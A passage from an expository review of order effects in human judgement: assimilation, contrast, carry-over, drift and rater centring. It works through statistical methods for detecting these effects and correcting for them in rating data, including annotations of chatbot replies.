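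The theory also needs an assumption about which items belong to the set. Petrov and Anderson describe a version by Parducci and Wedell in which people use the 12 most recent items. Suppose an excellent item replaces a poor one in this set without changing the lowest or highest value. Every item between the two drops by one rank, so its frequency value falls by 1/11 and its rating falls by 0.27 of a point on the scale from 1 to 7. The effect is the same whether the excellent item came one place or ten places earlier, so this version predicts a steady contrast that ends abruptly once the item leaves the set. A new extreme item has a larger effect because it also changes the range.

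### Is judgement purely relative?

The main dispute is about the relative judgment model's claim that people judge items without any lasting memory of the scale. Treisman and Williams argued against comparison with the previous item twenty years before Stewart and colleagues proposed their model. Each item seems slightly larger or smaller than it really is, at random, so comparing two items doubles the variance of the error and multiplies its standard deviation by √2, or about 1.4. But in experiments with weights, tastes and short durations, people were about equally precise with or without a standard item for comparison. Treisman and Williams concluded that people would compare successive items only if they had no better option. Stewart and colleagues believe that people have no better option, because memory for an exact pitch or loudness fades quickly.

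Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is Absolute Identification Always Relative?*, raised a more specific problem with the relative judgment model by looking at how accuracy depended on the size of the jump from one line length to the next. Under the model, a jump from 1 to 10 leaves nine possible labels, while a jump from 5 to 10 leaves only five, so it predicts more mistakes after the bigger jump. But in their data, people were most accurate after the biggest jumps.

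Stewart's reply, *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, confirmed the finding in three more datasets. In all of them, people were more accurate after the largest jumps than after medium ones. This is partly because the largest jumps always end at the top or bottom of the range, where people make fewer mistakes anyway. When Stewart fitted the original model to individual responses instead of averages, it predicted better accuracy after very large jumps, but the predicted improvement was too small.

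Stewart then changed the model so that people sometimes compare an item with the one two places back. In the sequence 9, 1, 10, they would judge the 10 against the 9 and ignore the 1. This version fitted better, but it still underestimated accuracy after the largest jumps in the two datasets that used lengths. People in those experiments may have had other things to compare with. In one, each response key was 101 mm from a "home" key, almost the length of the second-longest line.

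The change also makes the two sides harder to tell apart. Stewart accepts that if people could compare an item with any earlier one, the relative judgment model would become a model of remembered examples, much like its rivals. He places the models at opposite ends of a continuum from very short to very long memory. The two sides then disagree mostly about how long people remember earlier items and how much they rely on them.

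*Relative judgement is relatively difficult* (Guest, Adelman and Kent, 2016) tested whether people can do what the relative judgment model requires by asking them to report the size of the step from the previous line to the current one. People did this poorly, and their accuracy depended on step size differently than it does in ordinary identification. Identification was more like a task in which people matched a line to one of eight lines on the screen. This is evidence against the model, but not decisive, because people may be able to use a difference that they can't easily put a number on.

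People's accounts of their own methods suggest that they use a mixture of the previous item and more stable references. After Petrov and Anderson's experiment with feedback, 19 participants described how they had done the task. Six said they had used the previous item as a reference, five mentioned stable images of the shortest and longest distances, and four mentioned the middle of the range. One reported using the previous item only when it was fairly close to the current one. Such reports are not very reliable, but they fit the other evidence that false feedback carried over only partly and that Ward and Lockhead's participants remembered something of the old scale overnight.

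Stewart and colleagues accept that people have some lasting memory of a scale, but argue that it is too vague to be much use or that people don't use it. Researchers who think people do rely on this memory agree that earlier items also change responses. DeCarlo and Cross's model includes both kinds of memory by giving raters a recent reference and a lasting one.

### What each model implies for correction

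If the version of the relative judgment model without feedback is right, the difference between two successive ratings is more trustworthy than either rating alone. With λ exact, subtracting one from the other gives:

Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁ = (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) + α₁(uₙ₋₁ − uₙ₋₂) + … + noise

The errors accumulated from earlier ratings cancel out. An analyst could estimate the α weights from a long sequence and then work out the differences between items. This can't recover the overall level, because adding a point to every item would leave the differences unchanged. To recover the level, the analyst would need to include a few items of known value.

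To apply ANCHOR, an analyst needs the time of each rating as well as the order, because the effect of an earlier label depends on how long ago the rater used it. An earlier item can also cause both assimilation, through its label, and contrast, by moving an anchor. Subtracting a fixed fraction of the last rating would therefore be only a rough correction. A better correction would simulate the rater's memory through the whole session, which requires estimating several parameters for each person.

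Under criterion setting, the analyst would correct the boundaries between ratings instead of the ratings themselves. If the boundary between 4 and 5 was temporarily at 4.7, a "4" means the item seemed to be worth less than 4.7, not less than the usual 4.5. Items near a boundary may have received the wrong label, while items far from any boundary were unaffected. Subtracting the same amount from every rating would change the unaffected ones too. This is particularly relevant to yes/no labels such as "harmful", which have no number to subtract from, so the analyst can only revise the probability that the label was right.

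To correct a rating under range-frequency theory, the analyst needs to know which items the rater had in mind. Rearranging the formula with equal weights gives range value = 2 × judgement − frequency value. For the item of value 5 in the table, this gives 2 × 0.597 − 0.75 = 0.444 in the first set and 2 × 0.347 − 0.25 = 0.444 in the second. The results agree only because the sets had the same lowest and highest items. Items rated against the same set are already in the correct order, so the correction matters mainly for comparing ratings from different batches or people.

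These corrections can point in opposite directions. Suppose an annotator working without feedback rates a reply 5 after several excellent ones. Under the relative judgment model, the excellent replies probably raised the rating, so the correction should lower it. Under range-frequency theory, they lowered the rating, so the correction should raise it. If the two corrections are the same size, an analyst who picks the wrong model would double the error instead of removing it.

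## Telling assimilation, contrast and drift apart in rating data

An analyst who wants to correct an order effect has to find its direction from the ratings. This is hard because two reasonable analyses of the same ratings can give opposite results. Drift, the arrangement of the items and routine data cleaning can also produce patterns that look like assimilation or contrast.

### Opposite answers from the same ratings

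DeCarlo and Cross (1990), in *Sequential Effects in Magnitude Scaling*, reviewed experiments in which people heard a series of tones and chose their own numbers to match the loudness. Let s be the logarithm of a tone's sound pressure and r the logarithm of the number a person gave. One way to look for order effects is to predict the current number from the current and previous tones. Leaving out the constant, the equation is:

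rₙ = β₁sₙ + β₂sₙ₋₁ + error

A positive β₂ looks like assimilation to the previous tone, and a negative one looks like contrast. Another way is to include the previous number as well:

rₙ = β₁sₙ + β₂sₙ₋₁ + β₃rₙ₋₁ + error

The table shows β₂ for three sets of data, which Cross and Ward each published in 1973 and Jesteadt and colleagues in 1977.

| Data | β₂ without the previous number | β₂ with the previous number |
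|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0.055 | −0.026 |
| Ward | 0.177 | −0.111 |
| Jesteadt and colleagues | 0.100 | −0.104 |

In the last row, 10% more sound pressure in the previous tone is associated with a number about 1% higher in one analysis and about 1% lower in the other. Both analyses are correct, but they compare different things. When the analysis leaves out the previous number, β₂ compares trials that followed louder tones with trials that followed quieter ones. When the analysis includes it, β₂ compares trials on which people had just given the same number to different tones. Someone who gives a quiet tone a number usually given to a louder one is using high numbers at that moment, and may still be doing so on the next trial.

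### Errors that carry over

Suppose that the previous tone has no effect at all, but that part of each error persists:

rₙ = βsₙ + eₙ

eₙ = ρeₙ₋₁ + noise

Here ρ is the share of an error that carries over to the next trial. The previous error is the previous response minus the part that the tone explains, so eₙ₋₁ = rₙ₋₁ − βsₙ₋₁. Substituting this gives:

rₙ = βsₙ − ρβsₙ₋₁ + ρrₙ₋₁ + noise

The previous tone now has a negative coefficient, −ρβ, even though it has no influence on the response.

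An analyst can mistake a persistent rating error for contrast. In an invented example, 40% of a rater's error on one reply carries over to the next, and the rater has just given a reply a 6. If that reply was worth 5, the rater was one point too generous and will, on average, be 0.4 points too generous with the next reply. If it was worth 7, the rater was one point too harsh and will be 0.4 points too harsh with the next. So among replies that follow a 6, those that come after the better reply get lower ratings, which looks like contrast.

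Carry-over does not explain everything in the table. In the data from Jesteadt and colleagues, β₁ was 0.546 and the coefficient on the previous number was 0.382. Carry-over alone would give the previous tone a coefficient of −0.382 × 0.546 = −0.209, but the estimate was only −0.104. If the previous tone also has an effect β₂ of its own, its coefficient in the longer equation is β₂ − ρβ₁, so:

β₂ = −0.104 + 0.546 × 0.382 = 0.105

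This is assimilation, and it is close to the 0.100 in the analysis without the previous number. The same calculation gives 0.052 for Cross's data and 0.189 for Ward's. DeCarlo and Cross applied it to twelve published results on loudness and distance. Eleven had shown contrast with the previous item, and after the calculation eleven showed assimilation, though several estimates were close to zero.

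The conversion shows only that the data are compatible with assimilation. People might instead shift away from the last tone and towards their last number. The two accounts lead to the same equation, except that assimilation combined with carry-over adds a term for the tone two places back, −ρβ₂sₙ₋₂. In the worked example, its coefficient is −0.040, which is easy to miss in a small experiment.

Some newer experiments suggest that contrast is real. *Opposing serial effects of stimulus and choice in speech perception* reports that judgements of speech moved away from earlier sounds and towards earlier choices when the analysis included both. In *Dynamics of history-dependent perceptual judgment*, people who classified vibrations on a fingertip as weak or strong showed both effects, and the contrast grew with longer gaps between trials, whereas a leftover error would more naturally fade. Rats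 doing a similar task also showed contrast, but without the strong pull towards the previous choice, so carried-over errors are unlikely to explain their behaviour.

### A moving reference and a fixed one

DeCarlo and Cross proposed a reason for errors to carry over. In their model, people judge each tone against two references. One moves, because it consists of the previous tone and the number they gave it. The other is fixed, such as a remembered tone that they call "10". The equation uses the numbers themselves, not their logarithms:

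Rₙ = uₙ × (Rₙ₋₁ / uₙ₋₁)^λ × (R₀ / u₀)^(1−λ) × error

Here u is how loud a tone seems, R₀ and u₀ are the rating and perceived loudness of the fixed reference, and λ is the weight, from 0 to 1, on the moving reference, which is the previous tone. Suppose R₀ and u₀ are both 10, and someone has just rated a tone with u = 20 as 24, which is 20% too high. The next tone has u = 30. A person who relies only on the fixed reference (λ = 0) answers 30. A person who relies only on the previous tone (λ = 1) repeats the 20% error and answers 36. With equal weights (λ = 0.5), the answer is 30 × √1.2, or about 32.9.

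This produces exactly the errors in the derivation above. Let E be the number a person gives divided by the number that the fixed reference alone would produce, which is u × R₀/u₀. Dividing both sides of the model by that quantity leaves:

Eₙ = (Eₙ₋₁)^λ × error

Taking logarithms gives eₙ = λeₙ₋₁ + noise, so ρ equals λ. The carry-over in a person's errors measures how much that person relies on the previous item.

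If this is right, changing the reference people use should change ρ. In the main experiment, eight students each judged 200 tones in two sessions. They had to compare every tone with a single reference of their own choice in one session, and with the tone just before it in the other. The average ρ was 0.283 with the fixed reference and 0.557 with the previous tone, and seven of the eight students had a higher ρ with the previous tone. Three more experiments, in which people drew lines to match loudness, judged bursts of noise or judged the areas of circles, gave the same result. For circles, ρ was 0.035 with the fixed reference and 0.348 with the previous circle.

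The experiments also tested a rival explanation, that people who are unsure choose a number close to their last one. The more someone does this, the less they should respond to the tones, so the apparent contrast with the previous tone should shrink. In DeCarlo and Cross's model, the contrast should grow instead, because it comes from the term −ρβ. It grew in all four experiments, from −0.065 to −0.167 in the main one. When the analysis allowed for carried-over errors, the previous tone had a small assimilative effect that hardly depended on the instructions (0.084 and 0.096).

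The average number for each tone was also about the same under both instructions, but individual judgements were noisier with the moving reference. Carry-over multiplies the error variance by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 1.09 for the fixed reference and 1.45 for the moving one. Raters who compare each item with the last one may therefore have average ratings similar to everyone else's, but their individual ratings may be less reliable.

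These results show that comparison with the last item can cause carry-over, but they don't show that it is the usual cause. DeCarlo and Cross accept that a habit of repeating numbers may contribute. They also point out that errors would persist if the supposedly fixed reference changed slowly over the session, which is a form of drift.

### Drift that looks like carry-over

Drift makes neighbouring errors similar even if a rater pays no attention to the previous item. Suppose a rater grows stricter by 0.01 of a point with each of 200 items, ending two points stricter, and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 1. If the analysis ignores this trend, about 25% of each error will appear to carry over to the next rating, although none does. Including the item's position in the regression corrects for a steady trend, but not for a rater who wanders between strict and lenient.

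In *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025) simulated people who chose between two answers while the boundary between those answers drifted at random. The simulated people ignored their previous answer, but an ordinary analysis showed a tendency to repeat it. This false tendency was larger when the boundary moved further and returned more slowly. The drift also made the simulated people seem worse at telling the two kinds of item apart than they were.

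One proposed correction subtracts the apparent effect of the next answer from the apparent effect of the previous answer. A later answer can't influence an earlier one, so any apparent effect of the next answer must come from something like drift. Vloeberghs and colleagues cite work by Gupta and Brody showing that this correction fails for some habits, including repeating an answer whether it was right or wrong. Raters who get no feedback can't treat right and wrong answers differently, so the correction fails for those who have a habit of repeating answers.

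Vloeberghs and colleagues instead estimate the moving boundary and the effect of the previous answer together. In simulations with a true effect of 0.5, their model recovered that value, while a model with a fixed boundary overestimated it. With 50 people and 500 choices each, the estimated path of the boundary correlated at about 0.84 with the true path. These simulations used the same type of drift that the model assumes. The analyst also knew how strong the evidence was on every trial, and nobody has an equivalent measure for a chatbot's reply.

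Drift can also be quick. In the model fitted to real choices by 20 people, the boundary kept between 81% and 96% of its displacement from one trial to the next, so half of a displacement disappeared after about 3 to 17 trials. Looking at several lags helps to separate such drift from carry-over. The table compares the correlations between errors in two invented cases. In one, 45% of each error carries over to the next item. In the other, half of the error variance comes from drift that keeps 90% of its value from item to item, and the rest is independent noise.

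| Lag | Carry-over | Drift plus fresh noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The two cases are identical at lag 1 but very different by lag 3. In DeCarlo and Cross's main experiment, the correlations fell quickly, as expected with carry-over.

Testing whether order matters at all is easier. Fründ, Wichmann and Macke (2014), in *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions*, predicted each choice from the current stimulus and the previous seven stimuli and responses. They shuffled the order of the trials 2,000 times, keeping each response with its own stimulus, and checked whether the real order predicted choices better than the shuffled orders. It did for 19 of 22 observers, in a dataset of 187,051 trials. History accounted for 13.7% of the variation that the model attributed to either the stimulus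 or the history on difficult trials, and 1.4% on easy trials.

Shuffling removes both drift and carry-over, so a positive result does not identify the cause. It also doesn't show whether people tend to repeat their previous answer or switch. In the trials that Fründ and colleagues analysed, observers who looked for changes in brightness tended to switch answers, while those who listened for a faint tone tended to repeat them, although neither group received feedback after each trial.

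Carry-over can also make an influence seem to reach further back than it does, as Jesteadt and colleagues had argued. *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence* tested this with simulations in which only the last response had any influence. The usual analysis found a false effect of the stimulus two places back up to 65% of the time. Removing the effect of the last response before testing the older stimulus reduced this to between 6% and 8%, close to the 5% expected by chance.

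The researchers then applied the same correction to a 2014 experiment by Fischer and Whitney, in which four people reproduced the angle of a pattern. The apparent pull towards the angle shown two trials earlier fell from 0.90 to 0.42 degrees and was no longer statistically significant. But the new confidence interval ran from −1.11 to 1.96 degrees, so a real effect of the original size remains possible.

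### Similar items in a row

Laboratory experiments usually present items in random order, but a labelling queue may group replies by topic or by the model that wrote them. If good replies tend to follow good replies, high ratings will tend to follow high ratings even if no rating influences the next.

For example, suppose reply quality and the raters' random errors both have a standard deviation of 1, and the quality of neighbouring replies has a correlation of 0.6. The ratings of neighbouring replies then have a correlation of 0.3. An analyst who regresses each rating on only the previous one will conclude that an extra point on one reply adds 0.3 of a point to the next.

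Including the quality of the current reply would remove this false assimilation, but nobody knows that quality exactly. The average rating from three other people can be used instead. If their errors are independent and as large as the first rater's, this reduces the false effect from 0.3 to about 0.09. Adding more raters reduces it further.

Comparing one rater with the others can hide a real order effect if everyone saw the replies in the same order, because the comparison cancels any context shift the raters share.

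### Subtracting each rater's average

Some raters are more generous than others, which also creates false assimilation in pooled data. Consecutive ratings tend to be both high if the rater is generous and both low if the rater is strict. If raters' averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and each rater's ratings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, regressing the current rating on the previous one in the pooled data gives a slope of 0.2, even if each rater's successive ratings are independent. Analysts therefore often centre the data by subtracting each rater's average from their ratings.

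Centring ratings around each rater's mean creates a false contrast. If a rater gives only two ratings, such as 3 and 5, centring turns them into −1 and +1. The two centred values will always be exact opposites, whatever the rater thought of the items.

The effect is weaker with more ratings but follows the same logic. Take T independent ratings, each with variance σ², and subtract from one of them the average of the rater's other ratings. The previous rating makes up 1/(T − 1) of that average. Its covariance with the adjusted rating is therefore −σ²/(T − 1), and dividing by its variance gives the slope:

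slope on the previous rating = −1 / (T − 1)

Subtracting the average of all T ratings from both the current and the previous rating gives the same slope, which is −0.053 with 20 ratings per person, −0.020 with 50 and −0.010 with 100.

Hamaker and Grasman (2015), in *To center or not to center?*, found almost exactly these values in simulations. They studied how moods persist when people rate their feelings day after day, but the statistics are the same. The bias was larger when there was real carry-over. With a true average carry-over of 0.3 and 20 ratings per person, centring gave an estimate of about 0.23. With that many ratings, a real assimilation of 0.05 per point would disappear almost completely from the estimate.

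Recruiting more people does not reduce the bias, which depends on the number of ratings per person. The 95% confidence interval contained the true value of 0.3 in 76% of simulations with 20 people but in 20% of simulations with 100, because the larger sample narrowed the interval around a biased estimate.

Hamaker and Grasman found that leaving the previous rating uncentred almost removed the bias in estimated carry-over. With a multilevel model, which estimates the typical carry-over and the differences between people together, the average error was at most 0.007. In real diaries from 193 men, the carry-over in positive feelings about a relationship was 0.39 without centring and 0.35 with it. They still recommend centring for studying why carry-over is stronger in some people than in others.

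If the items came in random order and their quality is known, another solution is to use the previous item's quality instead of its rating. The regression should estimate each rater's generosity along with the effects of the items. Subtracting the rater's average beforehand would bring the problem back, because that average includes the previous item's rating.

### What a dataset must contain

To identify an order effect, researchers need a dataset that records the order in which each person rated the items. Many of the problems above can't be detected if the published file lists the items in some other order. The dataset should also include the time of each rating and any breaks. It should keep the positions of items that the researchers later discarded, because a reply that fails a quality check may still have influenced the next rating.

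Each rater should also see the items in a separate random order. The quality of the previous item is then unrelated to the quality of the current one and to how many items the rater has already rated, so clusters of similar items and drift can't be mistaken for an effect of the previous item. If every rater sees reply B right after reply A, all the ratings of B contain the same kind of shift, and there are no other ratings of B to compare them with. With separate orders, B follows a good reply for some raters and a poor one for others, so their ratings can be compared.

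Randomizing the order of items lets researchers estimate the total effect of the previous item, which is what the shorter of DeCarlo and Cross's two regressions estimates. Randomizing is not enough to isolate the effect of the previous rating, because raters choose that rating themselves. To test whether an item acts directly or through the rating it received, an experimenter has to change one without changing the other. Stewart and colleagues did something similar when they gave people false feedback, which changed the label they saw for a tone but not the tone itself.

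Finally, some items should appear more than once for the same rater, after different items. If the rater's opinion has not changed, subtracting one rating from the other removes u:

R₁ − R₂ = c₁ − c₂ + the difference between the two errors

If a person gives the same reply a 5 after a poor reply and a 4 after an excellent one, the difference could be chance, but a consistent difference in that direction over many such pairs is evidence of contrast. The analyst doesn't need to know how good the reply was. Ratings of the same reply early and late in a session reveal drift in the same way. The repeated ratings should be far apart, because a rater who remembers the first one may give it again.

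Small effects also take many ratings to detect. Suppose the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, and ratings after good replies differ from ratings after poor ones by 0.25 of a point on average. A study with equal numbers of each needs about 500 ratings in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. For a difference of 0.1 of a point it needs about 3,100, or 20 ratings each from nearly 160 people.

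## Recovering latent judgements from a sequence of ratings

Decontamination inverts a model of relative judgement to infer the latent judgements behind a sequence of ratings. Mozer and colleagues first tried this on a task with correct answers, so they could check the corrected ratings against those answers.

### Learning a correction from known answers

In each of two experiments, 76 people saw pairs of dots and rated the gap between them from 1 to 10. The gap had ten possible sizes. After some practice, they received no feedback, which makes the task closer to annotation than most of the experiments with tones.

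The simplest correction is a regression that estimates the latent judgement from the current rating and a few earlier ones:

estimate of uₙ = a + b₀Rₙ + b₁Rₙ₋₁ + b₂Rₙ₋₂

The analyst chooses the weights that best reproduce the true gaps in a set of training data. If ratings assimilate to the previous one, b₁ is negative and the correction lowers a rating that follows a high one, whereas b₁ is positive if ratings contrast with the previous one. The analyst therefore doesn't have to decide in advance which psychological theory is right, but does need true values for the training data.

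A lookup table can capture an effect that is strong in the middle of the scale and weak at the ends, which a regression with fixed weights can't. For each combination of current and previous rating, the table stores the average true gap in the training data. A 5 that follows a 9 might correspond to an average gap of 4.6, and a 5 that follows a 1 to an average of 5.3 (invented figures). The table needs much more data than the regression, because two successive ratings on a ten-point scale require 100 cells, and adding a third rating makes 1,000.

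Both of these methods use only earlier ratings, but a later rating can also be informative about an earlier item. Suppose that two replies are each worth either 4 or 6, with equal probability, and that the rater can give fractions of a point. A first reply worth 6 raises the second rating by 0.5, and one worth 4 lowers it by 0.5. Each rating also has random error with a standard deviation of 1. The first rating is 5, which fits 4 and 6 equally well, and the second is 6.5. The table shows how well each combination of values explains the second rating.

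| First reply | Second reply | Expected second rating | Relative likelihood of a 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.01 |

The two rows in which the first reply is a 6 account for 65% of the total, so the second rating has raised the probability that the *first* reply was a 6 from 50% to 65%.

Mozer and colleagues used a conditional random field to exploit this kind of information. A conditional random field is a statistical model that assigns a probability to a whole sequence of hidden values, given everything observed:

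P(u₁, …, u_T | all the ratings) = exp(sum of the scores for each step) / Z

The score for a step measures how well two neighbouring latent judgements fit together with the ratings around them. Z is the sum of the same exponential over every possible sequence, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With ten possible values and 100 items, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences. Because each score involves only neighbours, a computer can work along the chain and evaluate only about 100 combinations per step. The researchers also used psychological theories of relative judgement to constrain the scores, which reduced the number of weights to learn.

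### What the 20% is made of

The paper's main result is a reduction of over 20% in the error of people's judgements, but most of that reduction has little to do with order.

| Correction | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each person's bias | 14.8% | 11.1% |
| Undoing scale compression | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| Removing sequence effects | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| Sum | 24.6% | 18.6% |

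Personal bias is a tendency to rate everything too high or too low, and compression is a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. The sums average 21.6%, and sequence effects make up only about a fifth of that.

Subtracting a constant from all of one person's ratings, or stretching them all by the same factor, never changes which of two items that person rated higher. Only the third correction can change that order. For a developer who turns one rater's scores into preference labels, the relevant figure is therefore 4% or 5%, not 20%.

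This may understate the influence of order, because, as Mozer and colleagues point out, bias and compression may themselves come partly from sequence effects. It is easy to construct a case. Suppose each rating moves a fifth of the way from the current item towards the previous one:

Rₙ = uₙ + 0.2(uₙ₋₁ − uₙ) = 0.8uₙ + 0.2uₙ₋₁

When items appear in random order, the previous item is worth 5.5 on average, so the average rating of an item is 0.8uₙ + 1.1. An item worth 10 gets 9.1 and an item worth 1 gets 1.9. An analyst who looked only at these averages would see that the ratings are compressed and stretch the scale to correct them, even though this rater doesn't dislike extreme ratings.

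Carried-over errors can make a small bias larger in much the same way. If something raises every rating by 0.2 points, and half of each error carries over to the next rating, the bias grows to 0.2 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4 points. An analyst who removes bias before correcting for carry-over will attribute all 0.4 points to the rater's generosity.

The sequence model's 4% to 5% gain came on top of the gains from two simpler corrections. The experiments don't show how much of those earlier gains came from correcting order effects.

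### Estimating the judgements and the rule together

The 2010 method learns from true gaps, so it cannot learn from ratings of films or chatbot replies, which have no true value. *An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure For Improving The Reliability Of Human Judgments* (2011), a follow-up from the same research programme, estimates the latent judgements and the contamination rule together, using only the ratings and the identity of each item. The method is called iterated impression inference, or I³.

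A linear contamination rule with a memory of one item has this form:

Rₙ = a + b₀uₙ + b₁uₙ₋₁ + b₂Rₙ₋₁ + error

If the analyst knew every u, ordinary regression would give the weights. If the analyst knew the weights, the ratings would give the best estimates of u. Since neither is known, the algorithm alternates:

1. Start with a rough estimate of each latent judgement, such as the person's average rating of that item.
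2. Treat those estimates as correct and fit the weights of the contamination rule.
3. Treat the weights as correct and find the latent judgements that best explain the ratings, with the same value for an item every time the same person rates it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

A six-item example shows what contamination can hide. Suppose the two items worth 8 are one item, A, shown twice, and the two worth 4 are another item, C, also shown twice.

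| Item | A | B | C | A | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent judgement | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Rating | 7 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The rater thinks C is better than B, but gives both a 3 when they appear one after the other. The rater also thinks D is better than C, but gives both a 5 at the end. A's rating rises from 7 to 9 and C's from 3 to 5, although the rater's opinion of them never changes.

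The errors are −1, +1, −1, +1, −1 and +1, so each is the exact opposite of the one before. (Real errors are never this tidy.) Two neighbouring errors therefore cancel, and the sum of two neighbouring ratings is correct even though neither rating is:

A + B = 7 + 3 = 10

B + C = 3 + 3 = 6

C + A = 3 + 9 = 12

Adding the first and third equations and subtracting the second gives 2A = 16, so A = 8, B = 2 and C = 4. The next pair, A + D = 9 + 5 = 14, gives D = 6, and these values restore both lost orderings.

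That solution uses the rule, which the analyst would not normally know. To see the iteration at work, suppose the analyst knows only that each error is some multiple of the last one with its sign reversed:

error on item n = −b × error on item n − 1

The analyst starts from the average ratings and has to discover that b = 1. The table shows the result of each round of steps 2 and 3, using a least-squares fit to the five ratings that follow another rating.

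| | b | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratings | | 8 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Round 1 | 0.33 | 8.64 | 2.19 | 4.07 | 5.39 |
| Round 2 | 0.65 | 8.28 | 1.91 | 4.12 | 5.73 |
| Round 3 | 0.90 | 8.06 | 1.95 | 4.05 | 5.94 |
| True values | 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Plain averaging puts the four items in the right order because the opposite errors on A and C cancel, but it can't correct the errors on B and D because the rater saw each only once. The contamination rule, learned mostly from A and C, corrects those errors too.

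### How well it worked

*An Unsupervised Decontamination Procedure* tests the algorithm on people's ratings of the gaps between dots, their desire to see a film after looking at its poster, and the morality of actions.

With only a few ratings of each dot gap, decontamination lowered the error by about 10%. Once each item had about four ratings, it lowered the error roughly as much as one more round of ratings would. These results are consistent, because if errors are independent, the error of an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings. Going from four ratings to five therefore lowers it by 1 − √(4/5), or about 11%, while going from nine to ten lowers it by only 5%. Saving one round is useful for a project that collects four ratings per item but trivial for one that collects fifty.

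Decontamination improved prediction by 5.18% for the posters and 4.46% for the moral judgements, where it also improved agreement between raters by 2.13%. Gains outside a perceptual task are encouraging, but these measures are weaker evidence than a comparison with the truth. Better prediction is evidence that the model has found a real regularity in how people rate. That regularity could be a habit in how they use the scale, in which case the recovered number is still not quite the person's opinion of the film.

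Agreement is even weaker evidence. People have different moral views, and an accurate method should preserve those differences. If agreement means a small distance between people's scores, an analyst could also increase it by pulling everyone's estimates towards the middle.

### Repeated items are essential, and not always enough

If all six items in the example were different, there would be no unique solution, even if the analyst knew the rule exactly. The values 8, 2, 4, 8, 6, 4 give the correct neighbouring sums, but so do 9, 1, 5, 7, 7, 3 and the uncorrected ratings, 7, 3, 3, 9, 5, 5. Adding any amount to the odd positions and subtracting it from the even ones leaves every sum unchanged. Seeing A and C twice rules out such changes, because A must have the same value in positions 1 and 4, and the change would raise one and lower the other.

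Even with repeats, the ratings don't determine the level or units of u. In the linear rule, the analyst can double every u and halve b₀ and b₁, or add a constant to every u and adjust a, without changing the predicted ratings. The analyst therefore has to fix the level and units by convention, which is harmless for ranking one person's items but not for comparing people.

A more serious ambiguity concerns the rule itself. The last five ratings in the example also fit this one perfectly:

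Rₙ = uₙ + Rₙ₋₁ − 5

Under this rule, the rater adds the full previous rating to each new judgement and subtracts 5. The latent judgements are then A = 11, B = 1, C = 5 and D = 1. B gets 1 + 7 − 5 = 3, which matches the data, and C gets a 3 the first time and a 5 the second. Both rules leave the error on the first rating unexplained, but they rank D differently. D is well above C under the first rule and tied for worst under the second. The six ratings can't show which rule is right, even though they contain no noise.

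More data would usually make one rule fit better than the other, and an analyst could reject a rule that put latent judgements far outside the scale. But the algorithm can reach different answers from different starting points, because it multiplies unknown weights by unknown judgements. It also considers only the rules the analyst allows. If errors come from slow drift and the model includes only the previous item, the algorithm will still find the best previous-item rule, even though the previous item didn't cause the errors.

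### Whether people remember their earlier ratings

A rater who recognises a reply may simply repeat the old score. If the first rating was 0.5 too low because of the item before it, the second will also be 0.5 too low, whatever item precedes it. The algorithm would then detect no context shift and treat the score as a stable opinion.

In *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023) measured how much memory contributes to repeated ratings. Fifty people rated the beauty of 75 varied pictures from 1 to 7, and each picture had a short name such as "Rose". They later rated the pictures again, both by looking at them and from the names alone. The change from the first rating had a standard deviation of 0.91 when they could see the picture and 2.23, after a correction for guessing, when they had only the name. People therefore remembered little about how beautiful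 they had found each picture.

To work out what the repeated ratings would look like without memory, the researchers assumed that people combine memory and fresh perception in the best possible way. The precision of the two sources, which is one divided by the variance, then adds up:

1 / 0.91² = 1 / 2.23² + 1 / σ²

This gives σ = 1.00, so memory had made the ratings about 9% more consistent than they would otherwise have been. Removing the effect of memory raised σ from 0.64 to 0.73 for a set of nine varied pictures, and from 0.24 to 0.52 for a single picture rated again almost immediately.

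A modest number of other items between repeats therefore seems to be enough for pictures, but written replies may well be different. A striking error or a joke could make a reply easy to recognise, and a rater who remembers their verdict on a factual claim has no reason to work it out again.

The algorithm also assumes that the latent judgement of an item stays the same, which is only roughly true. Even with memory removed, ratings changed more in the set of 75 pictures than in the set of nine. Pombo and colleagues note that the larger set also meant a longer wait, so they can't tell whether the number of pictures or the passage of time was responsible. In a separate experiment, average ratings of 75 sunset photographs fell by about 0.2 of a point on later viewings, as if people had grown a little tired of sunsets. An algorithm that treats opinions as fixed has to count such changes as random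 error or, worse, as contamination.

### How much there is to remove

The same researchers provide a way to estimate the size of the problem before building a correction. People rated a set of 75 items, then rated it again in the same order and once more in a new random order. When the order is the same, earlier items should shift both sets of ratings by about the same amount, so the shifts cancel out when the sets are compared. The shifts shouldn't cancel out in a new order, so the ratings should change more.

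| What people rated | Change in the same order | Change in a new order | Share of variance due to order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty of varied pictures | 0.87 | 0.90 | 5%, not significant |
| Beauty of sunsets | 1.31 | 1.31 | none |
| Beauty of photographs from one fashion shoot | 1.13 | 1.20 | 11% |
| How squashed an ellipse was | 0.92 | 1.03 | 20% |

The changes are reported as standard deviations on a seven-point scale. For the ellipses, the variance rises by 0.21 when the order changes. If the shifts in the two orders are unrelated, each rating contributes half of that increase, so context typically shifts a rating by about 0.33 of a point. For the fashion photographs, the typical shift is about 0.29 of a point.

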